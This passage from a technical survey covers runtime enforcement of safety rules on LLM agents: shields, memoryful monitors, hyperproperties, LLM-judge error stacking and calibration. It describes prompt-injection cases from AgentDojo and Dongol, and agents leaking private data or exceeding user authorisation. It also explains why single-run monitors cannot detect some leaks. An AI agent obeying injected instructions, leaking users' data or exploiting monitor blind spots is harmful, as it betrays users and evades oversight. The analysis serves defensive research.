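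In *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025) reduce this computation by dividing the problem. In one example, an agent moves around a grid and observes only whether its square is the target, a trap or neither. Four smaller shields each cover a quarter of the grid. Each shield's model also includes the neighbouring squares the agent could enter next, and the shields share information about where the agent might be. The method worked in environments a hundred times larger than earlier model-based methods could handle.

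Unlike these shields, which divide the grid by location, a stack divides responsibility by rule. The archive's two permissive gates already had the same list of possible states, so sharing it would not have helped them. Besides sharing the list, they would have had to be cautious or to check both rules at once.

A list of possible states also ignores how likely each one is. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) points out that such lists can become too coarse to leave a usable shield. Its method instead keeps upper and lower bounds on the probabilities. A gate could then take into account that 95 of the archive's 100 files are press releases. The guarantee is weaker, however, because the bounds hold only with a certain probability, and the company has to decide how much risk of leaking a personnel file it will accept.

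### Who asked for the action

A gate may be unable to see who asked an AI agent to take an action. The tool call to pay Ben $300 can be the same whether the user asked for the payment or the assistant read a web page that told it to pay. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* tested monitors on recorded attacks and concluded that their value depends as much on what the trace records as on what the rule language can express. It considers trustworthy records of each piece of text's provenance (where it came from) a prerequisite for enforcing rules that depend on history.

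Ray isolated this factor in an experiment with AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests agents against outside text meant to divert them from their users' tasks. The experiment used the final tool call from each of 123 tasks, 97 set by users and 26 by attackers. Under the experiment's policy, only the user can authorise an action. Each call appeared in two versions with byte-identical text. In the authorised version, the instruction came from the user and an unrelated control text came from a tool's output. The unauthorised version swapped the two sources.

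Three language models running on local hardware rated each version's risk. Concordance is the share of pairs in which the unauthorised version received the higher score, with ties counting as half.

| Model size (parameters) | Unauthorised version scored higher | Tie | Authorised version scored higher | Concordance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0 | 123 | 0 | .500 |
| 3 billion | 15 | 108 | 0 | .561 |
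| 7 billion | 116 | 6 | 1 | .967 |

The 95% intervals are .533 to .589 for the 3-billion model and .939 to .988 for the 7-billion model.

A judge that received only the action would have a concordance of .500, however capable it was, because the two versions would look identical to it. The two larger models did better, so they must have used the information about sources. But recording a hidden fact only makes it possible for a judge to use it, and doesn't ensure that the judge will. The 3-billion-parameter model gave both versions the same score in 108 of 123 pairs, and the smallest model did so in every pair.

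Ray cautions that the experiment doesn't estimate accuracy on natural traces, real-world authorisation or safety in deployment. The sources were correct by construction, so the experiment also doesn't test an attacker who can make a tool's output look like a message from the user. It used only one model of each size, so it can't establish that size caused the difference. A high concordance also doesn't mean that a gate would make the right decisions, which depends on its error rates (Case 7). If the 7-billion-parameter model scored an authorised payment at 20 and its unauthorised twin at 30, the pair would count as a success, but a gate that blocks at 50 would let both payments through.

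## Case 6: harm that no single step or single run shows

A scheduling assistant reads its user's calendar and arranges meetings with people outside the company. The user lets it share when she is free or busy, but not why she is busy. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) uses an assistant like this to study violations that a gate misses when it checks one tool call at a time.

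The assistant can share too much over several messages, each of which would be acceptable alone. A gate that keeps a running total of what it has shared can prevent this. The assistant can also let the reason for a busy slot influence which times it offers, without mentioning the reason. This influence is much harder to catch because it shows only when someone compares two runs.

### Messages that add up

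Suppose the user also limits the assistant to telling each outside contact her schedule for only one day of each week. One day reveals little, but a whole week might show that she leaves at three every afternoon, perhaps for medical treatment. This limit is a safety property of a single run, because the assistant can't take back a second day's schedule after sharing it. Only the assistant's own messages can break the limit, so it is also a prohibition and stacks with other prohibitions under the conditions in Case 1.

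A memoryless check, which decides from the proposed action alone, cannot enforce the limit. Let *a* be a message that tells a contact about Monday, and *b* a message that tells the same contact about Tuesday.

1. A run that contains only *a* complies, so a transparent check must allow *a*.
2. A run that contains only *b* complies, so a transparent check must allow *b*.
3. The check gives the same answer to *b* whether or not *a* came before it, so it also allows *a* followed by *b*, which breaks the limit.

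Therefore, no memoryless check is both sound and transparent for this rule, and combining several doesn't help. If one allows the actions in a set *A* and another allows those in a set *B*, together they allow exactly the actions in *A* ∩ *B*, which a single memoryless check could also do.

*Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) makes the same argument about an agent that repairs a failed software release. The agent may select an unreviewed version and may send customers to the selected version, but it must record a review between the two steps. A memoryless check cannot distinguish a run with a review from one without, and a check of the final state detects the problem only after customers have reached the unreviewed version.

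A monitor's memory helps only if it holds the relevant facts. In their tests, a monitor that tracked the sequence of actions stopped every forbidden sequence, but it missed all 11 violations that depended on other facts, such as whether an authorisation was still current.

Pandey and colleagues tested two small open models on a calendar task in which the user had consented to disclosure up to a total limit. They ran each model 60 times under each guard. The table shows how many runs exceeded the limit.

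| Guard | Qwen3-30B | Gemma-4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Checks each action against the declared purpose | 20 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Tracks the total disclosed so far | 0 of 60 | 0 of 60 |

The difference between 22 and 20 could easily be chance (*p* = .85). The guard that tracks the total blocked none of the 120 control runs, in which the assistant had no reason to exceed the limit. The guard denies any action that would exceed the limit, so its perfect record on violations mostly confirms that the code worked. The more informative result is that Qwen3-30B broke the limit in about a third of its runs, even though nobody attacked it and each action passed its own check. A company that had tested only Gemma-4 might have concluded that it didn't need a guard.

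The total also has to persist across sessions. With Amazon's engine from Case 4, which checks only the current session, the assistant could share Monday in one session and Tuesday in the next. A monitor that keeps its memory between sessions can treat them as one trace, which makes the limit enforceable again.

### Offers that depend on the reason

Suppose a colleague at another company asks for a meeting on Tuesday. The user is busy at nine and free at ten and eleven. If the nine o'clock event is an ordinary meeting, the assistant offers ten. If it is a confidential job interview, the assistant offers eleven, perhaps to leave a gap. Either message is fine on its own, because the slot is free and the message gives no reason. But the choice depends on what the nine o'clock event is, so a colleague who knows how the assistant behaves could infer from an offer of eleven that something confidential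 is happening at nine.

To state the rule precisely, let *q*(*t*) be the request in a trace *t*, together with any other inputs that the offer may depend on. Let *d*(*t*) be the free/busy view of the calendar, and *r*(*t*) what the assistant discloses. Pandey and colleagues' purpose rule requires that any two traces *t* and *t*′ that the assistant can produce meet the condition

*q*(*t*) = *q*(*t*′) and *d*(*t*) = *d*(*t*′) ⇒ *r*(*t*) = *r*(*t*′).

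Choosing *d* and *r* takes judgement. Here, *r* covers which slots the assistant offers, to whom, in how much detail and with what explanation, but not whether it writes "Hi" or "Hello".

The purpose rule is not a property in the sense used so far, because it doesn't sort individual traces into acceptable and unacceptable ones. For such requirements, Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, introduced the more general notion of a hyperproperty, which is a set of sets of traces. A system satisfies a hyperproperty if the set of all traces the system can produce is a member of the hyperproperty. An ordinary property *P* corresponds to the hyperproperty whose members are the subsets of *P*. A limit on the mean response time over all runs is a hyperproperty that corresponds to no ordinary property, because a slow run is acceptable if enough other runs are fast.

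The classic hyperproperty in computer security is noninterference, which Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined in 1982. It requires that the actions of users with high clearance have no effect on what users with low clearance observe. For the assistant, this would mean that nothing in the private calendar affects what outsiders receive. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, points out that this is too strict for a calendar assistant, since its job is to disclose availability. The purpose rule is weaker because it lets the offer depend on *d*(*t*). Security researchers call this kind of deliberate release of information declassification.

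Dongol proposes a way to avoid writing a release policy for each task when an agent's plan is fixed before it reads any untrusted text. The proposal compares the real agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and the same monitor but never obeys instructions hidden in emails or web pages. The real agent is secure if an attacker who sends it such instructions can learn only the private facts that the attacker could also learn by writing to the reference agent. An injected "send your calendar" is then harmless if any genuine meeting request would have produced the calendar anyway, but an injection that extracts a password reset code is a leak. The comparison would not catch an assistant whose own plan favours eleven o'clock after interviews, because the reference agent would do the same.

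### Stacking rules about several runs

Clarkson and Schneider define safety for hyperproperties by replacing the bad prefix with a finite set of prefixes. A hyperproperty is a safety hyperproperty if every system that violates it can produce a finite set of prefixes that proves the violation, meaning that any system that can produce them all also violates it. If *k* prefixes are always enough, it is a *k*-safety hyperproperty. The 1-safety hyperproperties are the ordinary safety properties. The purpose rule is a 2-safety hyperproperty, because two runs with the same request and the same free times, one offering ten and the other eleven, together prove a violation.

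One of Clarkson and Schneider's examples needs *k* prefixes to show a violation. A system splits a secret into *k* pieces that are useful only together, and it must never output all of them, even across separate runs. If the runs happen one after another, a monitor with persistent memory can count the pieces, as it can count days of the week. Memory doesn't help with the purpose rule because the two runs are alternatives. The nine o'clock event is either a meeting or an interview, so only one of the runs takes place.

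Any conjunction of safety hyperproperties is also a safety hyperproperty, because Clarkson and Schneider construct a topology on sets of traces in which the safety hyperproperties are exactly the closed sets. The conjunction of two 2-safety rules is also a 2-safety rule, because a pair of prefixes that shows a violation of either rule also shows a violation of the conjunction. With an infinite conjunction, there may be no fixed number of prefixes that is always enough to show a violation. This happens, for example, if the ban on outputting all *k* pieces applies for every *k*.

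A single rule about pairs of runs can make the whole stack a requirement about pairs. Suppose the run that offers ten and the run that offers eleven each satisfy every other rule in the stack. Pandey and colleagues prove that no property of single traces can then be equivalent to the stack. An assistant that could produce only one of these traces would comply, so such a property would have to accept each trace. It would therefore also accept an assistant that can produce both, even though that assistant breaks the purpose rule.

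Enforcement does not carry over as well, because a gate can cause a violation of the purpose rule by blocking an action. Suppose the assistant always offers the earliest free slot, which is ten, whatever the reason for the nine o'clock event. The security team then adds a gate that blocks visits within an hour after a confidential interview, so that visitors don't meet the candidate. When the nine o'clock event is an interview, the gate blocks the offer of ten and the assistant offers eleven. The assistant complied with the purpose rule before the gate was added, and the gate enforces its own rule correctly, but together they reveal the interview. Halting the assistant would also reveal it, because the colleague would receive no offer.

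This is consistent with Clarkson and Schneider's result that removing some of a system's possible runs can never break a safety hyperproperty, because the gate also adds a run. It replaces a run in which the assistant offers ten with one in which it offers eleven.

Dongol gives a subtler example, in which a gate allows an email only if its text exactly matches a reply the user has approved. An injected instruction makes the agent try to send private data before it sends the reply. If the data matches the reply, the gate allows the injected email, which uses up the approval, and then blocks the planned one. The attacker receives the same single message in either case, but it arrives one step earlier if the texts match, so an attacker who can time messages learns whether they do.

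### Why a monitor of single runs misses every violation

Pandey and colleagues' central theorem is that if a monitor checks one run at a time and never raises a false alarm about the purpose rule, it never detects a violation of the rule either.

Suppose the monitor flags a trace *t*. An assistant whose only possible trace is *t* satisfies the purpose rule, because the only pair to compare is *t* with itself. Flagging *t* would be a false alarm for that assistant, and the monitor cannot tell from *t* alone which assistant produced it. A monitor that never raises a false alarm therefore flags nothing. In the example, flagging an offer of eleven would be a false alarm for an assistant that always offers eleven. This holds however intelligent the monitor is and however much of the run it records. The argument sharpens Schneider's reason for excluding information flow from what monitors can enforce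 (Case 1).

The theorem depends on a demanding standard, because the monitor may not raise a false alarm about any conceivable assistant. A company might tolerate some errors if most alarms were right. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, calculates how well a monitor can then do. Let *P*₀ be the probability distribution of traces from compliant systems and *P*₁ the distribution from leaking ones. The monitor's balanced accuracy is the average of the share of leaking traces it blocks and the share of compliant traces it allows. If the monitor allows the traces in a set *A*, its balanced accuracy is

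½ + ½(*P*₀(*A*) − *P*₁(*A*)).

The best possible monitor uses the *A* that makes the difference largest. Suppose compliant assistants offer ten in 60% of runs and leaking ones in 40%. If nothing else distinguishes them, no monitor of single runs can be right more than 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If the two distributions are identical, every monitor is right 50% of the time.

Language models can answer the same request differently each time, so if one run offers ten and another offers eleven, the difference may be due to chance rather than the interview. For such an assistant, Pandey and colleagues replace the rule with one requiring each offer to have the same probability whatever the reason. Comparing runs can then provide strong evidence of a violation but never certainty. Xu shows that detecting a difference of *ε* in the probabilities takes a number of runs proportional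 to 1/*ε*², so detecting a difference half as large takes about four times as many runs.

### What judges detect in one run and in two

Pandey and colleagues gave the calendar example to nine language models acting as judges. They varied the slots, the hidden reason and the wording to make ten scenarios, and repeated each three times. Each judge first assessed every step of both runs separately, and later received the two runs together. In the harmless control, the assistant offered the same slot in both runs. The overt violation was a step that forwarded data to an outsider because of an injected instruction.

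| Judge | Blocked a step of the violating pair | Blocked a step of the harmless pair | Blocked the overt violation | Flagged the violating pair when shown both runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.3, Qwen3.7-max and Qwen3-30B (each) | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 of 30 | 2 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 3 of 30 | 1 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
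| Llama-4-Maverick | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 17 of 30 |

All nine judges blocked the overt violation every time, so simple leniency doesn't explain the low figures for separate steps, which are expected given the theorem. Kimi-K2.6's three blocks probably reflect general caution, because it also blocked a harmless step. The last column shows that most of these models can recognise the problem once they have both runs, though Llama-4-Maverick still missed it in 13 of 30 cases. The study doesn't report how often the judges flagged harmless pairs, so the last column doesn't establish how accurate they would be as auditors.

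Xu's experiments measured both kinds of error. An assistant answered a customer's request for a personal detail, and a monitor had to decide whether the answer came from another customer's record. The wrong answers looked as plausible as the right ones, so a single transcript contained no evidence either way. The table shows the average balanced accuracy of monitors built on language models, the most advanced of which were GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.

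| What the monitor received | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| One run | 50.5% |
| One run, with instructions to imagine a second and compare | 50.4% |
| Two real runs | 65.8% |
| Two real runs, with instructions on how to compare them | 90.0% |

The second real run repeated the request after a change to the other customer's data. Newer models might do better with two runs, but not with one. Imagining the second run didn't help because the models usually repeated the answer they had already read. Their imagined answers matched the real second answer only 1.2% of the time.

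### An audit of Claude Sonnet 4.6

Pandey and colleagues tested whether Claude Sonnet 4.6 lets hidden reasons affect its offers. Across 80 scheduling tasks, they kept the free times fixed and changed only the hidden reason. They found no leak, which puts the leak rate below 3.7% per task with 95% confidence. The model also resisted an injected instruction and stayed within a narrow sharing permission in all ten trials of each, but with so few trials the true failure rates could be as high as 26%.

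The first analysis reported a statistically significant leak. When the researchers read the raw outputs, they found the model had offered the same slots in both conditions. Their software had counted a word that happened to appear more often in one condition. An audit can therefore raise a false alarm if its version of *r* includes irrelevant details.

The clean result covers only this kind of leak in these tasks. *Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) tested 15 agents on ordinary requests, such as sending a colleague the office supplies from a shopping list that also contains personal items. Claude Sonnet 4.6 disclosed something it should have withheld in 46.2% of 117 scenarios, and 12 of the 15 agents did so in more than half. These rates are probably much higher than in normal use, because the researchers searched for scenarios in which other models leaked. Someone who knew what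 the recipient was allowed to know could identify the leak in a single message, so a monitor of single runs could in principle stop it.

Testing each task once can miss leaks that happen only sometimes. In *AgentCIScope*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 12 agents on 936 tasks. The agents leaked in 32.5% to 94.4% of tasks in a single run, depending on the agent. Repeating each task five times raised these figures by 4 to 19 percentage points.

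### Blocking more than the rule forbids

A team can replace the purpose rule with a stricter safety property that a gate can enforce. The simplest one forbids any outgoing message after the assistant has read the reasons in the calendar. Like the cautious gates in Case 5, this blocks many compliant runs. If the calendar tool always returns the reasons, the assistant can never offer a time.

A less drastic option is to prescribe the answer. A property *P* of single traces guarantees the purpose rule exactly when it allows at most one disclosure for each combination of request and free times. The rule "Offer the three earliest free slots, in a standard message" does this. A gate that has the request and the free/busy view can check it, and the rule stacks with other prohibitions. The assistant loses flexibility, because the gate will reject a sensible offer of the fourth slot even if the assistant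 had an innocent reason for it.

Dongol proves a similar result for injected instructions. If a monitor permanently revokes every tool that an injected instruction could use by the time the agent first reads untrusted text, then the agent leaks nothing that the reference agent wouldn't. The proof, which Dongol checked by computer, assumes that each injected instruction triggers a single call and that the model's decision about when to obey doesn't depend on secrets or on the monitor's answers. But the monitor can't revoke the email tool of an agent that must answer an email after reading it.

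### Comparing runs

An offline audit like the one of Claude Sonnet 4.6 can find a biased assistant before or after deployment, but it can't stop a particular message. A monitor can do that only if it compares runs with the same purpose while the assistant is working. Pandey and colleagues reviewed six published guardrail designs and found that none makes this comparison.

Comparing runs at run time is feasible, though. *MELON* (2025) describes a defence against injected instructions that runs the agent a second time with the user's task replaced by a neutral one. If both runs make nearly the same tool call, the call probably came from text the agent read and not from the user, so the system treats it as an attack.

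For the calendar, the monitor could rerun the assistant, without sending anything, on a copy in which every event is labeled "meeting", and compare the two offers. The comparison has to cover every way the message might reveal the reason. In one of Xu's tests, monitors that compared only the requested detail caught 99.7% of leaks in that detail but 1.4% of leaks in an attribute the response mentioned in passing. Monitors that compared everything caught 90.4% of those incidental leaks but also flagged 75.7% of clean responses, because the assistant worded its answers differently each time.

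### Withholding the reason

If the monitor produces an offer from a calendar without reasons, the company might as well send that offer and discard the original. Pandey and colleagues note that their theorem does not rule out this kind of prevention, because it changes what the assistant knows and not what the monitor checks. An assistant that receives only the request and the free times can't let anything else influence its offer. But the company loses whatever the hidden information would have contributed. For example, the assistant doesn't know that the nine o'clock event is only a lunch the user would happily move, so it can't offer that time.

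*SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) describes a general system of this kind. A trusted gateway stores the raw data and gives the agent a reference number and a short summary. The agent can pass the reference number to a tool, but only a trusted component can turn it back into data, after checking that the policy permits the exact request. With GPT-4o mini as the agent, private data leaked in 3.23% of attacked tasks on one benchmark, compared with 93.95% without protection. On another benchmark, the agent's completion rate on ordinary tasks fell from 70.1% to 60.8%.

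The protection depends on what the summary includes. SecureClaw's summaries keep up to eight fields of a record and shorten long text, so a general-purpose summary of a calendar event might well include the title "Job interview". For the purpose rule to hold, the summary would have to contain only free and busy times. The assistant also must not find the reason elsewhere, such as in an email confirming the interview.

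Deciding what an agent needs is often harder than it is with a calendar. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes AirGapAgent, a design that gives an agent only the user data its task requires. The paper lists several unsolved problems, including how to determine what data a request in ordinary language requires.

### Capabilities that are dangerous only together

When a company adds capabilities to an agent, checking each addition separately can miss unsafe combinations. Spera (2026) proves in *Safety is Non-Compositional* that two sets of capabilities can each be safe even though their union is not.

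In Spera's model, some capabilities together produce others. The closure of a set of capabilities is the set plus everything its members can produce, directly or through further combinations. A set is safe if its closure contains nothing forbidden. The proof uses only three capabilities, *u*₁, *u*₂ and *f*, and one rule, that *u*₁ and *u*₂ together produce *f*. If *f* is forbidden, {*u*₁} and {*u*₂} are each safe, but {*u*₁, *u*₂} is not. For the scheduling assistant, *u*₁ could be reading the reasons in the calendar, *u*₂ writing to outsiders, and *f* telling outsiders the reasons.

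The title is consistent with the theorem that a conjunction of safety properties is a safety property, because the two results concern different operations. Stacking constraints intersects sets of traces, which leaves the agent with fewer possible runs, whereas combining capabilities gives it more. Let *T*₁ be the set of traces possible with *u*₁ alone and *T*₂ the set possible with *u*₂ alone. Both sets and their union, *T*₁ ∪ *T*₂, lie inside the safety property "*f* never happens". But an agent with both capabilities can also produce traces that use both, which are in neither set.

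Spera also proves that every subset of a safe set of capabilities is safe, and that the intersection of two safe sets is safe. So if each team's constraint only removes tools, stacking the constraints cannot make a safe agent unsafe.

The danger for a stack comes from rules that grant permission. Suppose one team permits the assistant to read full calendar entries, and another permits it to email outsiders. Each team may have correctly found its own permission safe without the other. Someone has to check the combined set, and Spera suggests listing the minimal unsafe sets in advance and testing whether the combined set contains one of them. There can be exponentially many minimal unsafe sets. But checking whether a given set is one of them takes only polynomial time, because it requires one closure computation for the whole set and one for each member left out. If this check were coNP-complete,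 as Spera claims, then P would equal NP.

Spera acknowledges that the basic phenomenon was already familiar from logic and computer security. Of 900 recorded runs from two benchmarks, 42.6% included a step that needed several capabilities at once. This suggests that such combinations are common, but not that those runs were dangerous. Spera has a commercial interest in the subject through an affiliation with the company Minerva CQ and a reported provisional patent on the paper's methods. The three-capability proof is short enough for readers to check.

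Spera concludes that no architecture that only checks components separately can guarantee the safety of the whole system. This conclusion applies to checks of what each component can do by itself. A gate that blocks *f* whenever the assistant attempts it does not depend on which capabilities the assistant has, but it must recognise every new way of doing *f* that an added tool allows.

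## Case 7: constraints checked by language-model judges

Another of Ray's rules forbids a company's email agent from ever sending personal data to a recipient who is not on an approved list. Code can compare an address with the list, but whether a text contains personal data depends on what it means. "Ben is out on Tuesdays until his dialysis ends" contains no identity number or home address, yet it discloses a medical condition. The gate therefore has a language model, the judge, score each email for risk, and it blocks any email whose score reaches a threshold.

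Ray's theorem on what a gate can enforce (Case 1) assumes that the gate receives correct answers. A judge sometimes answers wrongly, which changes what a stack of gates achieves. Let *P* be the constraint and *J* the set of traces in which the judge accepts every action. If the judge always gives the same answer to the same input, *J* is a safety property, like the set of runs that a policy engine allows (Case 4). The gate enforces *J*, even if *J* differs from *P*.

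A second judge, which accepts the set *K*, is supposed to enforce a constraint *Q* against promising discounts. Together the two gates enforce *J* ∩ *K*, which is also a safety property by the theorem on intersections, but the company wanted *P* ∩ *Q*. If the first judge accepts the email about Ben's dialysis, the second isn't meant to catch it, so a trace containing that email can be in *J* ∩ *K* but outside *P*. A single mistaken objection from either judge also excludes a trace that satisfies both constraints. How far *J* ∩ *K* differs from *P* ∩ *Q* depends on how often the judges err and whether they err on the same emails.

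### Several judges for one constraint

A judge's miss rate *β* is the probability that it allows a violating email, and its false-block rate *α* is the probability that it blocks a compliant one. Suppose *m* judges check the same constraint and the gate blocks an email if any of them objects. Ray gives bounds that hold however the judges' errors depend on each other:

max(0, *β*₁ + … + *βₘ* − *m* + 1) ≤ miss rate ≤ the smallest *βᵢ*

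the largest *αᵢ* ≤ false-block rate ≤ min(1, *α*₁ + … + *αₘ*)

The gate misses a violation only if every judge misses it, so its miss rate is no higher than the lowest miss rate among the judges. However, it blocks an acceptable action if even one judge wrongly flags it.

For example, one judge might miss 10% of violations and block 3% of compliant emails, while a second misses 20% and blocks 5%. Together they miss between 0% and 10% of violations, or 2% if their errors are independent. They block between 5% and 8% of compliant emails, or just under 8% if their errors are independent. In the worst case, the second judge catches no violations that the first misses and raises the share of compliant emails blocked from 3% to 8%.

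Language models' errors overlap a lot. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, where independent errors would have produced less than one such pair. Kohli converts the average correlation *φ* between two judges' errors into a number of equivalent independent judges,

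*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*),

where *k* is the size of the panel. With *φ* = 0.391, nine judges are worth 2.18, and a panel of any size with the same correlation would be worth less than 2.6. The correct answer in this study was the majority view of 100 people, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable disagreements.

In another test, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones, and that differences in model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove the shared errors. Even the average correlation can understate the risk for a gate that any judge can trigger, because such a gate fails only when all the judges fail at once. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that all the models in a pool were wrong at once on 3.0% of the questions in a hard test, while a standard statistical model predicted 0.5% from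 the correlations between pairs. According to the paper, this simple comparison exaggerates the gap.

Those studies concern general questions, but *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) is closer to safety. In it, the guard model Llama Guard 3 caught only about 5% of the harmful requests that the guarded model itself had answered. A company that multiplied the model's own failure rate by the guard's would greatly underestimate how often both fail.

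A gate can also require two judges to agree before it blocks. False blocks then can't exceed the smaller *α*, but misses are at least the larger *β*. Claude Code's automatic approval works this way, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. A fast filter checks each risky action and errs toward blocking. A slower judge, which writes out its reasoning, reviews only the actions the filter flags. Adding the slower judge cut false blocks from 8.5% to 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls, but raised misses from 6.6% to 17% on a set of 52 actions that went beyond what users had authorised. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to the action.

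Adding judges can't remove this trade-off if they all read the same text. Ray applies the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics. For given information and a given miss rate, there is a lowest possible false-block rate, and no combination of judges using only that information can go below it. A panel may come closer to this limit than its members do. To lower the limit, the gate needs more information, such as the earlier messages in the thread or the source of each instruction (Case 5).

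### Ten constraints and twenty steps

In a stack, the judges usually check different constraints. Suppose ten teams each install a judge that wrongly blocks 3% of compliant emails. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one judge blocks a given compliant email is

1 − 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 26%.

However the judges' errors depend on one another, the stack falsely blocks between 3% and 30% of compliant emails. The company gets little in return for the extra false blocks, because there is still only one judge checking whether an email discloses Ben's dialysis. To guarantee that the stack blocks at most 3% of compliant emails, each team would need a judge with a false-block rate of 0.3%.

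Misses accumulate over the steps of a run. If a judge misses 1% of violations and the agent attempts 20, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

if the errors are independent, and at most 20% in any case. It can be as low as 1%, for instance if the agent submits the same email 20 times to a judge that always gives the same answer. Twenty violations in one run is a severe test. If each of 20 steps has only a 10% chance of being a violation, independently of the others, the figure falls to about 2%.

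Published error rates give an idea of what to expect. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), which describes a guard in commercial use, reports false blocks below 1% and misses below 2%. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) reports 4.3% false blocks and 9.5% misses for a small guard model that screens prompts. Neither guard looks for personal data in emails, so the table only shows the effect such rates would have in a stack.

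| Rates from | False blocks, one judge | Any of ten judges, independent | Any of ten, at most | Misses per violation | A miss in 20 violations, independent | A miss in 20, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 3% | 26% | 30% | 1% | 18% | 20% |
| *Persona Guardrail* (upper limits) | 1% | 9.6% | 10% | 2% | 33% | 40% |
| *HaloGuard 2.0* | 4.3% | 36% | 43% | 9.5% | 86% | 100% |

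The upper bounds on false blocks hold only if the safeguards leave the agent's work unchanged. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, put seven safeguards around a small, older language model and sent it 100 harmless prompts. When the safeguards were tested one at a time, 60 of the prompts were refused by at least one of them. If the safeguards had refused prompts independently at the same rates, the expected total would have been 81, so they tended to refuse the same prompts, which reduces the total number of false blocks. But the full stack refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard refused on its own. Two of the seven change how the model generates its answer, so the others were no longer checking what they had checked alone, much like the rewriting controls in Case 3. On 400 harmless prompts from a benchmark of excessive refusal, the stack refused 398. Without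 safeguards, the model already refused 8% of the first set and 16% of the second.

### Calibrating a threshold

A team can limit its judge's misses by choosing the threshold from examples. Suppose it has *n* examples of violating emails, a run has *H* steps, and the team accepts a violation in at most a fraction *δ* of runs. Ray uses a method called conformal calibration:

1. The judge scores all *n* examples.
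2. The team computes *k*, which is (*n* + 1)*δ*/*H* rounded down to a whole number.
3. The threshold is the *k*th smallest score, and the gate blocks every email that scores at least that much. If *k* is 0, the gate blocks everything.

This works because a new violating email that is statistically like the *n* examples is equally likely to take any of the *n* + 1 places when its score is ranked with theirs. It gets past the gate only if its score is below the *k*th smallest example score, which puts it among the lowest *k* places. The chance of that is at most *k*/(*n* + 1), which is at most *δ*/*H*. Adding up the chances over *H* steps gives at most *δ*, even if the steps aren't independent.

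The key assumption is that the violations the agent will propose are exchangeable with the examples, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their joint distribution. The guarantee is an average over possible sets of examples and possible runs, so a particular threshold can do worse. It does not limit false blocks, since a gate that blocks everything would satisfy it.

Exchangeability can easily fail. Alotaibi and Ahmed set one detector's threshold to block about 1% of a collection of general instructions, and it then blocked 26% of the harmless prompts from a benchmark. That detector uses the model's internal activations and was calibrated on harmless examples, but a judge calibrated on last year's leaks also depends on next year's leaks being similar.

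Ray tested 23 judges, including open models, closed models and dedicated guards, on 132 instructions from AgentDojo, the benchmark from Case 5. Of these, 97 were user instructions, counted as compliant, and 35 were attackers' goals, counted as violations. Depending on the judge, a random violation scored higher than a random compliant instruction 66% to 86% of the time, with ties counted as half. No judge was significantly better than Gemma-2-9B, at 81%, and larger models were not consistently better than smaller ones. The test could typically detect only differences of about ten percentage points or more, so it doesn't show that the judges are equally good. The judges also received only the instructions, without the history that a real gate would have.

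Ray then split the items in half 500 times, calibrating on one half and testing on the other, with *H* = 1. At a target of 5%, every judge's threshold blocked everything. Each half contained 17 or 18 violations, and 19 × 0.05 is less than 1, so *k* was 0. A perfect judge would have blocked everything too, because there were too few violations to calibrate on.

The smallest useful number of examples at that target is 19. For runs of 20 steps, it rises to 399. If ten teams also divide the 5% equally among their constraints, each team needs 3,999 examples of violations of its own rule. The teams could instead calibrate the combined gate on a shared set of examples, but they would have to recalibrate whenever any team changed its judge.

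With looser targets for missed violations, the thresholds were no longer trivial but still blocked many compliant items. At a 10% target, Gemma-2-9B missed 1% of violations and blocked 78% of compliant items. At 20%, it missed 13.8% of violations, with an upper confidence limit of 26.4%, so its true miss rate may exceed the target.

Ray also shows that calibrating on whole runs instead of single actions avoids dividing *δ* by *H*. The recorded runs must then be exchangeable with the runs the agent will have under the gate. Runs recorded without a gate may not be, because blocking an action changes what the agent does next.

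### What a blocked agent does next

Consider two agents that each write an email with a 50% chance of containing personal data. If the email goes out, both then do something harmless. If a gate blocks it, agent A still does something harmless, but agent B writes another email with the same chance of containing personal data. Suppose the judge gives every action the same score, so it can't tell which ones are violations.

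Without a gate, the two agents behave identically, and the judge has the same error rates on both. To let no violation through, a gate must block the first email from either agent. With A it can then stop blocking, so it blocks 0.5 compliant emails on average, but with B it must also block the second email, which raises the average to 1. Ray uses a pair of systems like this to prove that no analysis of unguarded runs and judge scores can always determine how much blocking a guarded agent will need.

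This also affects what a gate should remember. For exact rules, Case 1 required each gate's memory to depend only on actions that took effect. With a fallible judge, a blocked proposal is evidence about what the agent may try next. In a two-step example that Ray solved exactly, with violations allowed in at most 5% of runs, the best gate with full memory blocked 0.55 compliant proposals per run on average. The best gate that used only the current score and the step number blocked 0.86, and the best with one fixed threshold blocked 1.14.

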